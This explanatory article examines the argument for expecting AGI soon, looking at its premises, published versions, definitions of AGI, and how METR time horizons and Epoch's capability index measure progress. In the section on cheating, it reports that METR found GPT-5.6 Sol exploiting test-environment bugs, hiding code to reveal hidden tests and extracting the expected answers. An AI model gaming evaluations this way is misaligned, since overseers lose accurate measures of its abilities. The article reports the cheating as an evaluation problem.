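# From fast AI progress and no known limit to the expectation of AGI: how the argument works and what it supports

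## The argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Researchers have long disagreed about whether and when anyone will build one. In the last few years, one argument for expecting AGI soon has spread from AI companies into policy papers and the press. Its premises are that AI capabilities have grown fast, that nobody has found a limit that would stop them short of human level, and that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Its conclusion is that AGI may come soon and people should prepare now.

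The argument combines about six claims, some with much better evidence than others. Knowing what AI companies do to improve a model makes it easier to tell these claims apart.

### What makes a model better

The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and its GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026. Each is a neural network, which uses billions of adjustable numbers called parameters to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd explains how companies improve these models. He published it in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026.

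In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the network text, much of it from the internet, and the network predicts the missing piece. Software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. This cycle repeats over trillions of pieces of data. More training compute (the number of calculations used in training) allows more parameters and more data, and the prediction error then falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call such curves scaling laws, though they are only regularities in past data.

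Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics puzzle, and the model writes out a chain of reasoning. If the answer is right, training makes that sort of reasoning more likely. In 2024 OpenAI applied this to its model GPT-4o and got o1, which scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer and outsiders cannot, even with half an hour of Google. In 2023 GPT-4 had done only slightly better than random guessing on the same questions. The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a machine can check quickly. It is much less clear how far the gains carry over to other tasks.

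A finished model can also spend longer on a question. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully reason for about a hundred tokens (fragments of words), and o1 for about 10,000, roughly what a person could produce in an hour. The OpenAI models that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, produced more than 100 billion tokens.

Numbers like these are why graphs of AI progress nearly always have a logarithmic axis. Draw the 100-billion-token run as a bar one metre high on an ordinary scale, and the bar for o1 is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic scale each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number, usually ten. The three runs then sit at heights 2, 4 and 11, and a reader can see them all. Steady exponential growth also becomes a straight line. If a quantity starts at y₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years

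log y = log y₀ + t · log g,

and its doubling time is log 2 / log g years. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fourfold a year, which means a doubling every six months. Better algorithms make the same compute go about three times as far each year. Multiply the two, and effective compute grows twelvefold a year and doubles in a little over three months.

Such graphs can make progress look more impressive than it is. Performance has tended to rise by a steady amount each time compute rose tenfold, so a straight line against a logarithmic compute axis means that each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Small gains can still matter a great deal in practice. A model that gets each step of a 20-step job right 90% of the time finishes the job about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it about 82% of the time.

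### Six premises

With that in hand, the argument comes apart as follows.

1. AI capabilities have grown fast and steadily.
2. The growth can continue for some years.
3. Nobody has found a hard ceiling below human level, that is, a level of capability that a method, or any machine, cannot pass however much anyone spends.
4. What is growing leads to general ability, and not only to better scores on the tasks that researchers measure.
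5. The date of AGI is uncertain, so early dates keep real probability.
6. The stakes are high, so that probability is a reason to prepare now.

Premise 1 is about past progress, and anyone can check it against measurements. Premise 2 is mostly about inputs: chips, electricity, money, data and researchers. Premise 3 is weaker than it sounds. Progress can slow almost to a stop without reaching a limit, so the absence of a known limit removes an objection but doesn't, on its own, give a reason to expect further progress.

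Premise 4 is the most vulnerable part of the argument because it could be false even if every measured curve rose on schedule for five more years. Todd thinks AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, but his strongest case against it is that this premise could fail. In that case, AI becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks, such as much of mathematics and coding, but stays poor at long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context, because such work offers no quick check for reinforcement learning to use. Most office jobs include a good deal of this work.

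Uncertainty about a date does not by itself justify the "so" in premise 5, because it does not put probability on early dates. Someone who cannot say whether a technology will take 50 years or 150 is very uncertain, yet assigns no probability to the next decade. The probability of early dates comes from premises 1 to 4, and premise 5 adds a reason not to remove it with a confident late forecast.

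### How much follows

People who accept the argument often disagree about which conclusion they have accepted. The most modest is that near-term AGI cannot be ruled out. This requires premise 3 to hold, but premises 2 and 4 only have to be possible, and fast past growth (premise 1) is not required. The conclusion is easy to support but uninformative, since a great many things cannot be ruled out.

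The claim that near-term AGI has substantial probability needs positive evidence. Premise 1 matters here because past growth is the main reason to expect more of it, and premises 2 and 4 must be fairly likely. Suppose, for illustration, that growth has a 70% chance of continuing into the early 2030s and, if it does, a 50% chance of producing general ability by then. Together these give a 35% chance, which few people would ignore for something this large.

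The boldest conclusion is that near-term AGI is more likely than not. Even if both chances in the example are raised to 70%, their product is only 49% (leaving aside routes to AGI that bypass the current trends). This conclusion therefore requires premises 2 and 4 to be close to established. Uncertainty about the date, which helps the modest conclusion, weakens this one, because a wide spread of possible dates leaves less probability for any one short period.

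Premise 6 assumes one of these conclusions and gives advice based on it, but doesn't support any of them. How strong the assumed conclusion must be depends on how burdensome the preparation is.

### Three versions in print

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. Their plan rests on five assumptions:

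- **Current paradigm continuation.** Developers go on building frontier systems in the present way, with growing compute and data, learning and search, and better algorithms.
- **No human ceiling.** AI capabilities do not stop advancing once they match those of the most capable humans.
- **Uncertain timelines.** Nobody can date the arrival of highly capable AI, and the plausible dates include some before the end of the decade.
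- **Potential for accelerating improvement.** AI that automates research could speed up the research that produces better AI, in a loop.
- **Approximate continuity.** General capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps. Progress may still be abrupt by the calendar if AI accelerates those inputs.

The list only partly matches the six premises. "No human ceiling" is a stronger claim than premise 3, which requires only that nothing stop AI before it reaches human level. The basic argument does not need the assumptions about acceleration and continuity, which concern how fast AI would advance and how much warning people would get. Premise 4 is missing from the list. The closest match is a claim, given in support of "no human ceiling", that AI development has trended towards more general and flexible systems.

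Shah and colleagues' conclusion is also modest. They claim only that it is "plausible" that powerful AI will exist by 2030. That is enough for a safety plan. They reason that if progress stalls early, the plan will become less relevant, but so will the dangers it was meant to address.

Todd's article for 80,000 Hours aims higher and argues by extending several trends. He expects the present drivers of progress to last until at least 2028. One trend is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For coding and similar technical work, it has recently doubled every four months. Another is revenue from frontier AI, which is about $100 billion a year and more than tripling annually. If that continued, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, and Todd guesses that systems earning that much would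 be close to AGI. He also expects chips, power and research talent to run short around 2030, and this shapes his version of premise 5. If AGI is most likely to arrive while inputs are growing fastest, its probability should be concentrated in the next few years and decline afterwards.

He calls a probability below 10% before 2030 "overconfident". His own rough figures are 40% for a fast scenario in the next few years, 30% for a medium one before 2036, and 30% for everything else, though he says these can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. So he holds two of the three conclusions, that AGI has a substantial probability by about 2030 and that it is more likely than not by 2035. The fast scenario is the most likely of his three but still has a probability below 50%, so when someone calls early AGI "the most likely outcome", it makes sense to ask which alternatives they are comparing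 it with.

The shortest public form of the argument appears in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that if exponential progress in AI continues, which he granted is "not certain", it "cannot possibly" take more than a few years for AI to overtake people at "essentially everything". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the sentence for a general readership on 26 January.

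Amodei's sentence is a conditional. Premise 2 is the "if", and he supports it with a decade of past growth (premise 1). He describes the exponential as AI getting predictably better, with more compute and training tasks, at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". Getting from the skills researchers can measure to "essentially everything" requires premise 4, which the sentence leaves out. For that reason alone, "cannot possibly" is too strong. Amodei gives his own odds more carefully in the same essay, as a "decent chance" within one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. His is the boldest of the three conclusions, and his company sells the systems in question.

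### What counts as AGI

These authors are not all forecasting the same thing. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a paper on how AI companies use the term, points out that the companies' definitions leave open whether AI is compared with the best human, an average one or one picked at random, and whether it must match that human on all tasks, most or some. Three definitions show how much these choices matter.

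Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult. They use a model of human intelligence from psychology, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, to divide cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a tenth of the total score. A system counts as AGI if it scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. GPT-5 already had the full tenth for mathematics, so the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, hundreds of them by 80,000 Hours' count, would add nothing to a later model's score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this standard to the claim that AGI has already arrived and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail it, because it requires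 matching the adult in all ten domains.

Shah and colleagues use "Exceptional AGI" as their threshold, a level that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. A system at this level does at least as well as 99% of skilled adults at "a wide range" of tasks that involve no physical work. That demands far more skill than a well-educated adult has, but "a wide range" is a less strict requirement than ten required domains.

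The third definition is economic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, much as OpenAI's charter does. A system could meet this definition despite a serious gap in its abilities, if most paid work did not require the missing ability. A system could also pass the test by Hendrycks and colleagues without meeting the economic definition, since they leave out specialised professional know-how and say that the test does not directly predict automation.

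The choice of definition can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the "full automation of labor", the corresponding date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the 69-year gap to the time economies take to adopt new capabilities, but they also list it as an effect of framing. The framing explanation is hard to avoid, because once machines do every task better and more cheaply, few jobs should take another seven decades to automate. They also report that wording alone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

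Forecasters who define their milestones precisely still differ, but by less. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives dates for an "Automated Coder" milestone, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to 80,000 Hours, the group expects AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. Measurable effects on the economy could come later still. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and note that both may be right.

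## How capability growth is measured

Researchers need a measure that works for both GPT-4 and the models of late 2026 to support premise 1, that AI capabilities have grown fast and steadily. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of scored test problems) don't stay useful that long, because they distinguish models only while scores lie between guessing and full marks. For example, o1 scored 70% on GPQA Diamond in 2024, so later models could beat it by at most 30 percentage points. Once the best models get nearly everything right, researchers call the benchmark saturated. The top scores then level off whether or not models are still improving.

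METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by measuring how long people take to complete them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks.

### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's 2026 task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program scores each result as a pass or a fail.

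METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate the result.

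METR then turns a model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it run commands and use tools, and has it attempt each task about six times. METR does not count how long the AI takes.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the human time, t. METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log h − log t).

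This is a logistic curve. The fitting software picks the values of h and β that best match one model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h · (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

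Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, for example, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, its chance of success is 81% on a one-hour task and 40% on a task that takes a person 24 hours.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, though people often read them as the time the AI works alone. An agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when its estimated horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

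### From seven months to four

The 2025 results lay close to a straight line when horizons were plotted on a logarithmic axis against release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of nearly an hour. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. METR's more exact figure is 196 days, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. Even if horizons doubled only every 223 days, they more than tripled every year.

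METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reported faster growth. On the enlarged set of tasks, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161 days), or grown nearly sevenfold a year.

Some of that speed came from the change of tasks. Over the same years, the old set gives a doubling time of 165 days (129 to 211). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper, even though the models themselves haven't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Growth since 2023 still looks faster than the longer trend on either set, but how much faster depends on which tasks METR included.

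Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

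Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. The 80% horizon is more relevant to deciding how much work to hand over unchecked. The uncertainty intervals are also very wide, and the one for Opus 4.6 runs from less than a working day to more than a week.

### Running out of long tasks

The width comes mostly from saturation. In a logistic model, the information that one attempt provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing the task. This is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time and about 0.01 for one it passes 99% of the time, so an attempt at the easier task provides about 4% as much information. METR therefore needs tasks close to the horizon it is trying to measure. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of them, METR has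 few failures from which to estimate its limit.

In March, soon after joining METR, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the tests were nearly saturated and that it had become very hard to tell different levels of capability apart near the tests' upper limit. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

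Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but someone has to time people doing them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared such estimates with the times people later took, and found that 80% were within a factor of four of the true time. A task that really takes ten hours could therefore easily be labelled as taking 3 hours or 35.

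Random errors in the task lengths inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest labels will include a disproportionate number whose lengths METR overestimated. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

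The growth rate is much less sensitive to these errors than the horizons are. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the line on the logarithmic graph would shift upwards without changing its slope. The errors distort the doubling time only if the percentage error changes with task length. Suppose METR's times are right for four-minute tasks, around GPT-4's horizon, but twice too long for 12-hour tasks. Then one of the roughly seven and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 comes from the error, and correcting it raises the doubling time over those three years from about 140 days to about 160.

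*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested this more thoroughly by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but counting the failed human attempts, which METR discards, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

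### The wrong shape of curve

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, refitted METR's data on 26 models. They let difficulty for AI rise with human time at whatever rate matched the results, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

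This result is compatible with exponential growth in horizons, but it undermines the idea that each doubling stands for the same amount of progress. After GPT-4, models crossed the flat stretch of the scale, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so some of the doublings since 2023 were easy. The later doublings, on tasks of an hour or more, came on a part of the scale where longer tasks are harder for AI.

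Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. In METR's note, altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes reduced its 50% horizon, the headline score, from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the method probably accounts for some of the gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 in the table.

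METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of its tasks are public. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6, the best model, falls by nearly five hours (40%), to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR believes the high scores are genuine.

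### When the successes are not real

A model can also pass a task by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

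METR could score these runs in different ways, and the choice decided the result:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours (5–40) |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving such runs out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR concluded that none of the numbers was a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Relying on the trend is reasonable for assessing a model's risks, but a result interpreted using the trend cannot count as new evidence for that trend.

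On 20 November METR published a rebuilt version of its time horizon chart. The full title of the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

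The exponential has continued well past the range of the old tasks, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR originally compared models with people who were timed on the tasks, whereas the upper end of its measure now relies largely on researchers' estimates of how long people would need. Premise 1 can hold even if these estimates are quite imprecise, because it requires rapid growth, not an exact number of hours. Whether the hours carry over to ordinary work bears on premise 4, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds far shorter horizons in internal data from OpenAI and Google.

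### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times. It uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who have sat different papers. The theory gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is then

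P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula for a mathematics index that the group built on the same principle. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a discrimination of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. With a discrimination of 3, that model has a 95% chance, and a model one unit below the difficulty has a 5% chance.

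A computer estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the recorded results. This works because some models have been tested on more than one benchmark. If some models from 2024 were tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Models tested on only one of the two can then be placed on the same scale. Epoch AI can therefore keep adding harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate, without paying an engineer to spend a week on each problem.

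METR's curve has nearly the same formula, with log h in place of θ and log t in place of b. But METR measures a task's difficulty independently, by how long the task takes people. The ECI has no such independent measure, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, and is broader but harder to interpret. Its scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty, for example, would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI aligned its mathematics index with the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, but these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

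Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, like degrees Celsius. If he is right, the ECI can show that one model is better than another, but a rise from 130 to 140 may not represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150. Claims about the rate of progress are then much shakier, because stretching the top of the scale a little would make a straight trend line curve upwards and show acceleration.

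Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study of Anthropic used the ECI to estimate that the company's rate of progress had roughly doubled. But a high ECI score does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the ECI both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

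One partial defence against a misleading scale is to look at several scales that researchers have built in different ways.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures:

- the ECI, with data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from Time Horizon 1.1;
- its mathematics index, which combines problems from school competitions up to FrontierMath, a much harder set;
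- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

It fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first data point, and the other letters are values that the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | Growth it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump, a new pace or both |
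| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant proportion |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

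Since the time horizon is expressed as a logarithm, a straight line already means exponential growth in hours. The "exponential" curve would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, using at least four or five points, and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the data for the next six months. Then it added one more observation and refitted the curve, repeating this until the data ran out. It also tried prediction windows from three to twelve months.

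Epoch AI repeated this analysis on four versions of each series, because the choice of models can affect the apparent pace. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI also dropped observations and ranked the curves again to check whether the ranking depended on a few data points. Any curve that beat the top-ranked curve overall in at least 5% of these reruns stayed on the list of best performers.

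On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress from 2023 onwards accelerated rather than following a single straight line. The best fit across the three was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models, the kind that began with o1 in 2024, started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. The broad conclusion held in all four versions of the data, but several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on an exact rate.

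The split describes what happened well, but using it to forecast in 2023 would have required knowing that reasoning models were coming. It is also unclear which feature of those models made the difference, because within a few months developers had expanded reinforcement learning, let models spend more computation on each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning. Some evidence points to the written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without it on 43 benchmarks. Under those conditions, GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take a person about three minutes, and the length of question that frontier models can handle has doubled only about once a year since 2019.

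WeirdML V2 was an exception because a single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. But the series includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change of pace.

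Epoch AI itself doubts that the acceleration is general. The three measures that sped up draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where AI companies have deliberately tried to improve their models and where a machine can check the answers. Given how reinforcement learning works, one would expect progress in these areas to speed up even if progress on everything else had continued at its old pace. The agreement between the three measures would be stronger evidence of a general acceleration if one of them had measured, say, negotiation or legal advice.

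## What extrapolation assumes

Fast growth in the past does not by itself give a date for AGI, so forecasters usually extrapolate the trend, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and reading future values off it. For time horizons, the arithmetic takes two lines, and most disputes are about its inputs or whether the curve will keep its shape.

### From a trend to a date

Suppose the best models have a horizon of H₀ today and that it doubles every d months. After t months the horizon is

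H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d).

Setting H(t) equal to a required horizon H* and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = d · log₂(H*/H₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, and d is how long each one takes.

In September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the best models could do three-hour tasks from METR's set with 80% reliability. A month of work is 167 hours by the count in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), so reaching month-long tasks would take 5.8 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, as in the recent trend, models would get there in about 23 months, in August 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about 41 months, until February 2030.

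An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, so choosing four months or seven moves the date by a year and a half. Errors in the two horizons matter much less, because the wait depends only on their logarithms. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests, very tentatively, that its 80% horizons should be about 20% higher, which would bring the date forward by one month at the faster pace. Even if the required horizon were ten times longer, so that AI had to manage ten-month projects instead of one-month ones, that would add only log₂ 10 = 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one.

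So a forecaster can be badly wrong about how good models are, or how good they need to be, and still miss by only a year or two. This is the main attraction of extrapolating an exponential, but it depends on four assumptions:

1. The causes of past growth persist, or equally strong ones replace them.
2. The curve that fits the past has the right shape for the future.
3. The metric keeps its meaning at higher values, so that a horizon of a month measures the same kind of thing as a horizon of an hour.
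4. The threshold marks the ability of interest.

### Whether the causes persist

Time horizons have grown because companies bought more compute, found better algorithms and, since 2024, trained models to reason. The choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time therefore depends partly on what caused the growth. The four-month pace began when reinforcement learning took off, and part of that gain can happen only once. As 80,000 Hours points out, reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so its share can't grow much further and its compute can grow only about as fast as the total. If the faster pace was largely a one-off catch-up, a doubling time closer to seven months is the better assumption.

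According to the article, a new driver of progress has turned up every year or two, because researchers start looking for one when the old one shows diminishing returns. This reasonably explains why the trend has been so steady. It also means that anyone who extrapolates the trend is betting, based on a handful of past cases, on inventions that nobody has made yet.

### Exponentials and S-curves

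A common objection to such forecasts is that every exponential ends. The total number of cases in an epidemic, for example, follows an S-curve: it grows exponentially at first, then levels off as fewer people remain to infect. Nobody seriously disputes the general point, but measurements from the early part of an S-curve contain almost no information about when it will bend.

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve,

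S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

K is the height of the plateau, m is the midpoint, when the curve has reached half of K, and r is the early growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 next to it hardly matters. The curve is then almost the same as

E(t) = K · e^(−rm) · e^(rt),

which is an ordinary exponential. A little algebra gives the exact relation between the two:

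S(t) = E(t) · (1 − S(t)/K).

The S-curve therefore falls below the exponential by the percentage of the plateau it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the plateau, 10% lower at 10%, and 50% lower at the halfway point. METR's estimates for individual models are often uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a forecaster could easily miss the bend until the curve was about halfway up.

Early data also don't determine the height of the plateau, K. They determine r and the product K · e^(−rm), but not K and the midpoint m separately. If K is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, the early part of the curve is the same.

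The table compares an exponential with two S-curves. All three start with a doubling time of four months and reach about three hours in September 2026.

| September of | Exponential | S-curve with a plateau of 1,000 hours | S-curve with a plateau of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.8 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 2025 | 22.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 2026 | 3.0 hours | 3.0 hours | 2.9 hours |
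| 2027 | 24 hours | 23 hours | 19 hours |
| 2028 | 192 hours | 161 hours | 66 hours |
| 2029 | 1,536 hours | 606 hours | 94 hours |

Up to 2026, the exponential and the two S-curves differ by at most 3%, far less than the measurement error. After that, the S-curve with the lower ceiling never reaches a working month, while the one with the higher ceiling reaches it only about a month later than the exponential. An eventual end to growth therefore counts against a forecast only if growth ends below the required level or not far above it.

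### A plateau that did not arrive

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) looked for a slowdown by fitting a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The midpoint of their best fit was 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already been slowing for months.

A logistic curve reaches half its plateau at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed midpoint and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied plateau was below about five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was 12 hours. The change of task set explains some of the difference, since it had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but a plateau 55% higher would still be under eight hours. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week.

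The fitting method probably contributed to the error. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fits its trend to their logarithms. Without logarithms, a ten-minute miss counts the same for GPT-2, with its two-second horizon, as for GPT-5. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve, and the long exponential stretch before them has very little influence.

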